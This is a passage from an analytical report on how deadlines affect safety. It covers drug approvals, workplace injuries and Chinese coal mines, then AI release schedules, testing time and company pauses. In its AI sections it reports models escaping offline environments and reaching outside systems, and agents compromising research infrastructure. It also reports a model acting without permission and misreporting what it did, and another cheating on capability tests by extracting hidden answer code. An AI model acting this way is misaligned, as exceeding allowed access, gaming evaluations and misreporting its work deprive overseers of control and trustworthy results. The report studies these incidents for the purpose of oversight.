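The FDA stood to lose money if it missed its review limits. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked for a similar rush before dates that carried no formal penalty. They studied 3,312 drug approvals in the United States from 1980 to 2016, and 4,871 in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December accounted for 15 per cent of approvals in the United States and 21 per cent elsewhere, while the other months averaged 7 to 8 per cent each. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month.

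The review limits cannot easily explain this pattern, because they run from the day a company applies and differ between countries. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so a rush to improve its annual figures should have come then. The timing of the surges also varied with local holidays. American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, while approvals elsewhere did not. Approvals in Asia rose before the Lunar New Year. However, Cohen and colleagues count Japan among the countries that celebrate it, even though Japan has celebrated New Year on 1 January since 1873.

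The researchers concluded that regulators like to finish pending work before a new period begins. December approvals were especially numerous in years when the agency had approved few drugs earlier, much as Soviet factories raised output when they had fallen behind plan. If the researchers are right, people hurry to meet dates even when nobody will punish them for being late, as the theory of goals as reference points predicts. However, news reports often count approvals by calendar year, so a low annual total might still embarrass an agency.

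Part of the surge outside the United States could come from how the dates were recorded. Those dates come from a commercial database of when each drug was first listed as registered or launched. If its compilers entered the last day of the month or year whenever they were unsure of the exact date, they would have created a similar pattern. The American dates come from the FDA, and the December surge in the United States is smaller but still large.

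Drugs approved before these informal deadlines had significantly more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The difference was greater for drugs approved in especially busy Decembers. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The estimate is rough and relies on side-effect reports, which doctors, patients and companies often fail to file. Widely used drugs also attract more reports, so the researchers checked the American results using data on how widely people used each drug.

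The researchers found little sign that regulators had saved their hardest cases for December. Drugs approved then were no more novel than others and had not spent unusually long under review. Companies also did not seem to be timing their applications to get a lenient December decision, since there was no surge of standard applications in February or of priority ones in June.

The data do not include the dates of rejections, which makes it harder to tell whether regulators became more lenient. If rejections rose as much as approvals in December, regulators may simply have made more decisions. Even then, hurried reviewers could have caused harm by approving too high a dose or missing a dangerous interaction with another drug.

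Patients may not have been worse off overall despite the additional side effects, because a hurried approval may help more people than it harms if regulators are usually too cautious. Cohen and colleagues had no data on the benefits, but they pointed out that excessive caution would not justify relaxing the standard only in December. They suggested spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or reviewing some drugs from busy periods again before final approval.

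The paper, published in American Economic Review: Insights in 2021, cites work by FDA officials and by Schick and colleagues (2017) that questions how robust the 2008 findings on formal deadlines were. The evidence that drug regulators hurry before a date is therefore stronger than the evidence that this harms patients.

### Injuries and profit forecasts

Managers of listed companies face a different kind of target, the profit forecasts published by stock market analysts. A company's share price may drop if its profits fall just short of the forecast. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or narrowly beat the forecast with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably, using injury records that American workplaces had given to the federal safety regulator. An article reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers as *Workplace Injuries Are More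 Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017) gives the sample as 35,350 annual records from 868 companies.

Injury and illness rates were 5 to 15 per cent higher at the companies that barely met the forecast. In a trade report on the study, OHS Insider describes this as about one worker in 24 injured each year instead of one in 27. These companies also gave employees more work and cut discretionary spending, which can include safety training and maintenance.

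Companies that missed the forecast are a useful comparison because they presumably had financial troubles too. If hardship alone caused the injuries, they should have had at least as many. But some of them probably also pushed their workers hard and still missed the forecast, in which case the true effect of the pressure would be larger than the study's estimate.

A surge in orders could produce the same pattern without any pressure from investors. It would give employees more work, cause more injuries and lift profits just past the forecast, though it would not explain the spending cuts as easily. The injury records are also annual, so they cannot show whether accidents became more common in the last weeks before a company closed its accounts, as they should have if managers were hurrying to meet that date.

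### Chinese coal mines during political meetings

A political date can also make officials more careful. Each year every Chinese province holds the "two sessions", meetings of its legislature and its political advisory body. A mine disaster during the meetings would embarrass the officials responsible for safety in front of their superiors. In *The impact of political cycle*, Nie, Jiang and Wang (2013) compared months with and without these meetings in each province from 2000 to 2010 and found that coal mines had significantly fewer accidents and casualties during the meetings.

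The season is one possible reason, since provincial meetings tend to fall in January or February, around the Lunar New Year, when many mines close and miners go home. Nie and colleagues allowed for other differences between periods, which should remove most of this effect as long as the provinces did not all meet in the same month.

The fall in accidents seemed to come from limiting production rather than from better safety measures, and mines may make up the lost output later. Suppose a mine halves its output for two weeks and recovers the loss over the next month. If each tonne carries the same risk as before, the same number of miners will die over the year. If the mine hurries to catch up, more could die.

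Mine owners and officials might also have hidden some accidents until the meetings were over. Researchers have long doubted China's official mining figures, partly because the figures often leave out subcontracted workers. Nie and colleagues found a larger fall in accidents in provinces with stronger media. This is some evidence against concealment, since accidents should be harder to hide where journalists are active, but officials there would also have had more to gain by hiding them. Large disasters are harder to conceal than single deaths, so a fall in both would be stronger evidence that accidents had really fallen.

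Officials' career prospects seem to matter, as the fall was also larger where the vice-governor in charge of safety could hope for another term. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, found something similar among Chinese companies. Workers at politically connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at unconnected ones, but the gap was smaller in provinces where safety regulators had to meet safety targets to win promotion. As with the mines, regulators who need good figures can get them by preventing deaths or by undercounting them.

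The two sessions have the opposite effect from a launch date, largely because no mine has to deliver anything by the opening day, so they are not a political deadline in the strict sense. The meetings make an accident more damaging, and a mine manager can avoid one by doing less work, whereas tying a launch to an anniversary adds pressure not to delay.

Some dates increase the political damage from both a delay and a disaster. In the worked model, a politician who would lose 30 units by missing the week-12 date keeps to it. If a disaster on the anniversary would hurt him twice as much as one on another day, he would keep to the date only if missing it would lose him more than about 71.5 units, so he would wait. An audience can therefore make a deadline safer if it would see the failure and the decision-maker would get the blame. Apollo had such an audience, unlike the R-16.

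### From routine decisions to rare disasters

Researchers could hardly study rocket launches in the same way, because there are too few. The space shuttle, for example, flew 135 times in 30 years. Suppose 1 per cent of launches without a political deadline end in disaster and a deadline doubles the rate to 2 per cent. A study would need about 2,300 launches in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

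Drug approvals are much more numerous, but a reviewer's position is different from a launch director's. Everyone can count approvals as they happen, while side effects may take years to appear and may never be traced to one hurried week. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people will neglect safety in such conditions. A rocket explosion is immediate, which gives the people in charge a stronger reason to be careful. A review deadline roughly triples the odds of a black-box warning, but that doesn't mean an anniversary triples the danger of a launch.

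Regulators can also correct many of their mistakes by changing a label or withdrawing a drug after the first reports of harm, so it may be reasonable for them to accept some errors in exchange for speed. Correcting a faulty parachute after it fails can't save the capsule's crew, and managers who know this may behave differently from the FDA's reviewers.

The finding about outside experts may be more relevant to rockets and reactors than the counts of withdrawn drugs, because using a safeguard less often is closer to accepting a hazard than a side effect that came to light years later. NASA recorded its waivers of safety requirements, so researchers could look for the same effect there by testing whether managers granted more waivers as schedule slack ran out. The test could include the many shuttle flights that landed safely.

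## AI release dates and the time given to safety testing

AI companies choose their own release dates, and no regulator like the FDA has to approve a new model. Before a launch, the company's staff and some outside evaluators test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and whether it follows its instructions. If the model is finished late and the launch date doesn't move, they have less time for these tests. Journalists reported in 2024 and 2025 that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had rushed its tests before launches. In 2026, however, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic delayed models or stopped training for safety reasons.

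### What fixes a release date

Competition is the best-supported influence. In April 2025, people involved in OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

The evidence that share offerings and funding rounds influence release dates is little more than a coincidence of timing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, a few days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions the timing but does not claim that the listing influenced it. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it had more than one reason to want a new model that month. None of the reports on the launches discussed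 here cites a promise to a customer as the reason for a release date.

OpenAI released models so often that autumn that one was quite likely to come out just before any event. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, described its pace as "breakneck". Together with CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) ("New AIs are already too powerful to be released"), his article gives these dates:

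- early September: GPT-6 Astra
- the week of 21 September: GPT-6 Sol and Luna
- 5 November: GPT-6 Cyber, for a small group of vetted customers
- 17 November: GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol
- 23 November: a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT

About a quarter of the days in this period fell within five days after a launch. Some of these releases were variants of earlier models, so OpenAI did not have to start its testing from scratch each time. Anthropic's releases were further apart, at least in the previous winter. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 eight weeks later and Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks after that, on 5 February 2026.

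Like NASA's plan for 24 shuttle flights a year, frequent AI releases could leave less time to examine each model. But a company also loses less by cancelling a model if the next one is only weeks away, so the overall effect on safety is uncertain.

### The week of tests for GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously, and it later adopted a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. Its first big chance to apply the framework was GPT-4o, which its leaders planned to launch in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Three unnamed people said that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry so that the company could meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

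A member of OpenAI's testing team, also unnamed, confirmed that the evaluations had taken a week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

This is good evidence that the date shortened the testing, because the company's own representative agreed that it had been squeezed, but it is weaker evidence that anyone accepted a hazard. Employees expected the model to pass, and the article does not identify a test that the team left out. The single week also covered only the evaluations under the new framework. Red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had worked with versions of GPT-4o since early March, about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May, and continued until late June, about six weeks after the launch.

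The team had also prepared for the date by rehearsing the tests for several weeks and having human evaluators ready in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it agreed with company leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would keep the date but launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This plan offered no protection against a danger that the testers missed in their hurry, and the team warned OpenAI's safety advisers that they would have limited time to study the results.

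William Saunders, a former employee who had worked as a research engineer, made a similar complaint under his own name. He said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February 2024, before the tests of GPT-4o in May, so he was not describing those tests.

### The reports of shorter testing in 2025

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing time sharply. Its eight sources, who were staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken several months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the company hoped to release its o3 model the following week. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before its 2023 launch, and Windows Central notes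 that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

If some dangers take that long to find, a few days of testing will usually miss them. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers need 60 days on average to find a dangerous ability and are equally likely to find it on any day. They would have about an 11 per cent chance of finding it within a week, 37 per cent within four weeks and 95 per cent within six months. If ten such teams searched independently, the chance within a week would rise to about 69 per cent. OpenAI relied partly on this kind of argument when it replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

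Automated tests can save time only if testers already know roughly what to look for. GPT-4 was much less familiar to its testers than o3 would have been, so some of the extra months spent testing it may have gone into inventing the tests. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had about two to three weeks to evaluate o3, rather than "just days".

The report also described a test that OpenAI had apparently stopped doing. The company had said it would retrain models on specialist material to find out how dangerous they could become if someone set out to misuse them. According to The Decoder, it had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini mentioned such a result for GPT-4o but gave none for newer models. This is better evidence of lost safety work than the number of days spent on testing, though OpenAI may have skipped the retraining because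 it is expensive. The company said that no standard required this kind of test and that it documented its methods openly.

Another complaint was that testers often worked on a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model that OpenAI was still changing. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Testing a checkpoint gives evaluators an earlier start, so a company that tested only finished models would have to launch later or test for less time.

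### Days of access for outside evaluators

Outsiders can't easily check a company's own tests, but some evaluators and companies publish how long external testers had with a model. miclchen compiled these figures with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked them, so individual entries may contain mistakes. The table shows most of the figures since late 2024.

| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Time reported |
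|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
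| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Only GPT-5 may have met that standard. METR received access to the model exactly 20 business days before its launch, but it is unclear whether that access lasted until then.

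Published testing times have not declined steadily. The evaluator METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. The trend is hard to judge because the evaluators were doing different work and many companies never publish how much time they gave. A short testing period may also have a cause other than a deadline, such as a company handing over a model late to protect its secrets.

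The launch of Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of a release for which an evaluation did not happen. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first version 12 days before the launch and a second version two days after that. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take "a significant amount of time". Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. By launching without the assessment, it knowingly accepted a gap in what it knew about the model. However, other evaluators and Anthropic's own staff had tested the model, and Apollo might have needed much more than 20 days.

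### Problems that more days would not solve

Evaluators also face limits that have little to do with time. METR had access to GPT-5 for longer than usual, but it concentrated on whether the model was capable enough to cause certain kinds of catastrophe. It did not assess whether the model would follow its developers' intentions, or whether people could misuse it to make weapons.

In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model could complete half the time. The model cheated on the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if it left out the attempts that involved cheating. METR did not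 consider any of these figures robust, but it concluded from other evidence that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

More time might have helped METR write tests that were harder to cheat on. METR would still not have known whether models were learning to hide bad behaviour from the company's monitors. It thought the usual pre-release tests could not establish this, because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI's lawyers also had to approve the report. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

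OpenAI said it gave GPT-5.6 its "most extensive evaluation period yet" before its general release. If so, it reversed the trend the Financial Times described, but a figure in days would make the company's claim easier to check.

### A rule that depends on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release. The company revised it in April 2025, and *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that it no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revised framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. METR was still using this version in June 2026.

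The rule makes some sense, because a second dangerous model may add little harm if people can already use the first. But if several companies had such a rule, each could cite another's launch as a reason to lower its own standards. The required public statement should at least make it easier to find out whether OpenAI has used the rule, whereas outsiders can rarely tell whether informal pressure from competitors has influenced a company.

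### Delays after an incident

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its models had gone beyond the limits of a test or training run. It announced the first pause, for two weeks, in August. The second followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to work offline gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

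During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the faults they found before resuming training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of this only on 23 October. Outsiders have had little chance to check the repairs. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found separate weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

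Anthropic likewise paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks over the summer and, according to Exame, temporarily suspended some tests in which models had internet access. By then, both companies had reported that models under test had reached other organisations' systems.

These pauses show that the companies could interrupt their schedules once a danger was obvious. They are weaker evidence of what the companies would have done without an incident. The incidents are also not evidence of schedule pressure. OpenAI traced the one in September to a configuration error, which can happen with or without such pressure.

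### Delays before an incident

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of test results. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Astra sometimes took actions without permission and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

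Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* makes clear that this model was not the one that had reached the internet eight days earlier. But the decision to shelve it came after months of incidents involving other OpenAI models, which had probably made everyone more cautious. It also came the day before the company's annual developer conference, which OpenAI had used in the past to present new products (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Having to face developers without the model evidently did not stop the company from shelving it.

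Jain said that OpenAI had wanted a model that gave up less easily on hard tasks, but that the same persistence made it more likely to exceed its instructions. Customers would want a more persistent model, so it is less likely that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse for dropping a poor product.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. The short wait supports the idea that frequent releases make it easier to cancel a model, and it also raises the question of how much had changed in seven weeks. Bloomberg reported improvements in professional work and efficiency, but not how the new model did in the two evaluations that had counted against GPT-6.1.

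In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, comes well before release. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it acts on human intentions. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that the delay could last longer if the safeguards were not ready.

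Amodei described six weeks as substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, and that their price had fallen below the offer price six days before. Investors might have disliked a delay, which makes the decision more convincing. But Amodei was also calling for laws to control the pace of all such companies, and a voluntary delay helped him make that case. The delay's effect on the model's release date is unknown, because Anthropic could make up time later.

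Meta's delay is the hardest to assess. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had held back a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. He was arguing at the time that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present the company as careful.

| What gave way | Timing | Length | Main basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
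| OpenAI's August training pause | After an incident | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's training environments | After an incident | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's September training pause | After an incident | 11 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Before any known incident with this model | Never released; successor in 50 days | OpenAI's head of safety systems |
| Meta's Muse model | Before any incident that Meta has linked to it | Unclear | Zuckerberg |
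| Anthropic's next model | Before an incident | At least six weeks | Amodei |

All six accounts come mainly from the companies themselves, which have good reason to publicise delays that make them look responsible and to keep quiet about keeping a release date despite a bad test result. The public record therefore probably includes a larger share of the releases that were delayed than of those that companies kept on schedule at some risk.

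### Staff warnings and tests before training

Employees may reveal information that their companies do not. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who were worried about the gap between the power of new models and people's control over them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that some thought training of new models should stop, and some feared that executives would put commercial interests first. The sources were unnamed and mainly described what might happen, whereas the Washington Post's sources in 2024 had described a particular week of tests, which OpenAI could confirm or deny.

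In reply, OpenAI said its new safety requirements might slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us", but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The September incident, which happened during training, supports this last point. A company that postpones a launch can still be exposed to such a danger, so the date when training or internal use starts may matter more than the release date.

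Companies have begun to add safety checks at these earlier points. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block the model's use inside the company. On 18 November it published rules that require risk assessments at several stages of development, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) ("Anthropic and OpenAI models in development are too powerful to control, and staff fear they cannot be released safely").

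Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model can help develop its successors. A fixed wait protects testing time because if the model is two weeks late, the earliest date for using it also becomes two weeks later. But the wait helps only if staff use it for testing, and Anthropic can shorten it at any time because it set the rule itself.

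## Announced AGI dates and how AI schedules compare with political deadlines

AI companies release new models every few months and also announce dates for much larger advances, sometimes years ahead. These often concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Such a date may be a goal, like Kennedy's lunar pledge, or only a forecast, which people can revise if it turns out to be wrong. A company that sets a goal intends to meet it and can move staff and computers to do so. Governments also set targets, often for other people to meet.

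### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI gave September 2026 as the date for an AI system that could do research at the level of an intern, and March 2028 for one that could do more advanced research. The Information reported both dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) described an "internal belief" that by the second date AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. Neither is strictly an AGI date, though Altman and Pachocki expect the automated researcher to help with "the transition to the post-AGI world".

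OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that the company had reached its goal of an AI research intern, "according to our measurements", and was making strong progress towards the AI researcher due in 2028. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

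The definition includes no minimum success rate, so outsiders cannot tell how comfortably the system passed. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI is handing to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also reported that researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown as well.

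The agents' success rate is more relevant, and it generally rose between January and July, based on results that OpenAI classified using an AI system. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This doesn't disprove the claim, because an intern works under direction. But OpenAI gave no such figure for tasks lasting a few days, the length mentioned in its definition.

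Pachocki's prediction for September therefore came true, according to his own company. An outside group could have tested it more convincingly by choosing research tasks that take several days and setting a pass mark in advance. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and argued that AI companies should be required to publicly track how much AI is improving itself.

### What OpenAI would lose by missing a date

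OpenAI would probably have lost little by missing its September date. The date was for a level of performance inside the company, so a delay would not have held up a product launch. Missing the March 2028 date could matter more if investors come to rely on it. *奥特曼押注2028* ("Altman bets on 2028", 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, notes that Altman and Pachocki published their plan on the day OpenAI confidentially filed to go public. The outlet doubted that this was a coincidence but offered no evidence that the filing had influenced the 2028 date.

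A vague goal is also easier to meet. The R-16 had to leave the ground by 7 November to be called a success, but in March 2028 OpenAI will very likely have some system it can call an automated researcher. Managers who can choose a generous definition have less reason to take a dangerous shortcut. But staff might believe an exaggerated claim and supervise the system less closely. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems.

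OpenAI interrupted its work that summer despite its September goal. On 20 July, seven weeks before the announcement, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. But this is only weak evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of the goal, because researchers could apparently meet the goal with agents they were already using.

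### Government targets in China and the United States

China's main dated targets are for the use of AI, not for AGI. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), China's cabinet, the State Council, told ministries and provincial governments that the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices would exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society", in support of the government's wider modernisation programme. In its English summary, the government says only that it expects to surpass the 2027 figure.

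The passage that sets these targets does not define penetration. Provincial officials who need good figures could therefore count devices that people own but hardly use, as Soviet officials counted power stations that still had to be tested. The hazard would depend on where the devices were. The list includes phones and watches, but the guideline also promotes AI agents in high-risk workplaces and AI for public security. It asks officials to introduce AI into government "in a safe, steady, and orderly fashion", which is much harder to measure than the number of devices.

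The American programme has more precise dates, though most are for planning. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an executive order of 24 November 2025, directed the energy secretary to build a shared AI platform for science. He had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 120 days to choose the first datasets and plan how to add others securely. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, he was to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version on at least one challenge, if money was available.

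Officials showed the platform in July, after several delays and false starts, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. Like the companies that started their reactors at zero power before 4 July, the department seems to have met a date partly by attempting less. Security testing also began early. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, the mission's director, Darío Gil, said that teams had been using AI to attack their own systems "from day one".

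The programme's largest goal is to double American scientific productivity and impact within a decade. It is not in the order, but the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists it among the mission's aims a year later. The goal puts little pressure on anyone now, because scientific productivity is hard to measure and the president who launched the mission will have left office by the end of that decade.

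Money is a more immediate limit. In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) explain that an executive order can assign tasks but cannot provide new funding or legal authority. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, both chambers of Congress had rejected a request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office. Gil called the mission "a decade-long endeavor" and said a lack of funding was limiting it. Kennedy's deadline helped NASA protect its budget, but the Genesis dates have not yet had that effect.

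### Dates set for safety

Governments and companies also set deadlines for making AI safer. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Delaying a launch gives engineers more time to find faults before anyone is exposed to them, but when a safety requirement is delayed, people may already be using the systems it was meant to make safer.

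Anthropic (2026) publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. The company hopes the dates will act as a "forcing function" that gets departments to work together, which is the usual argument for using deadlines to impose discipline. The table compares some of the first dates with what happened, based on the company's own account in *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026).

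| Goal | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on keeping customers' data to detect misuse | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| First phase of a prototype high-security research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Checks that models follow Anthropic's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Done in part; goal retired on 19 October |
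| Automated search for ways around biological-weapons safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

On all 24 combinations of question and safeguard, the automated search matched or beat the best attempt by outside participants, who had been competing for rewards. Finishing almost three months early suggests the deadline was loose, so it may not have been what motivated people.

The security project shows how easily a safety date can move. Anthropic postponed the first phase ten days before it was due because it wanted its people and resources for another security goal. That may have been the safer choice, but the delay had few consequences for the company. Nothing in the public roadmap requires Anthropic to hold back a model if it misses one of these dates. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the items are "public goals" and not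 commitments.

Anthropic also uses a forecast to decide when its safeguards should be ready. It thinks that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could plausibly automate, or greatly speed up, the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. The forecast is a little like a technical window, because the safeguards are useful only if they are ready in time. But Anthropic can slow its own training, whereas orbits fix the launch window for Mars. The target date for its broadest set of security improvements is 1 July 2027, which could be too late if such systems arrive early that year.

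### AI schedules and political deadlines compared

The table compares two kinds of AI date with a launch for an anniversary and with the shuttle's flight rate before the Challenger accident.

| | Anniversary launch | Shuttle flights | AI model releases | OpenAI's 2028 goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the date | Political leaders or officials | NASA, after promising frequent flights | The company | The company |
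| One date or a rate | One date | 24 flights a year by 1990 | A rate, usually without a promise | One date |
| Cost of slipping | Prestige, and up to a year's wait for the next occasion | Customers, and the claim to routine flights | Customers, and ground lost to competitors | Some prestige, perhaps investors' confidence |
| Exposure to the hazard | All at once | All at once on each flight | Often in stages | Gradual, inside the company |
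| Can people reverse it? | No | No | Sometimes | Staff can stop using the system, but may not undo its effects |
| Hazards before the date | Fuelling and ground tests | Ground work | Training, testing and internal use | Training and internal use |
| Test of readiness | Flight tests, which officials may skip | Launch rules, which managers may waive | Mostly the company's own rules | A general description with no pass mark |

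AI companies have the advantage that they can release a model in stages, offering it to a few customers, watching what happens and restricting it if something goes wrong. Altman and Pachocki seem to have this process in mind when they compare AI with cars, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws and driving licences. The comparison depends on early accidents being small enough to learn from. A company also cannot recall a model once other people have copies of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and withdrawing a model does not undo an attack already carried out with it.

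Because an AI system can do harm during training or testing, some AI accidents may resemble the Apollo 1 fire, which broke out during a rehearsal, more than a launch accident. An automated researcher might never be released publicly, so outsiders who watch only for releases could miss the most dangerous period.

Computers can also be switched to other work more easily than a rocket can. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that it could be dangerous in cyberattacks. In the training work that the company analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent over the following week, but computing for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that total use fell by about 2 per cent. In the worked model, switching to other models would lower *c*, the weekly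 cost of delay, and make it easier to wait. But the switch makes people safer only if the other models are less dangerous.

### The Manhattan Project and electricity

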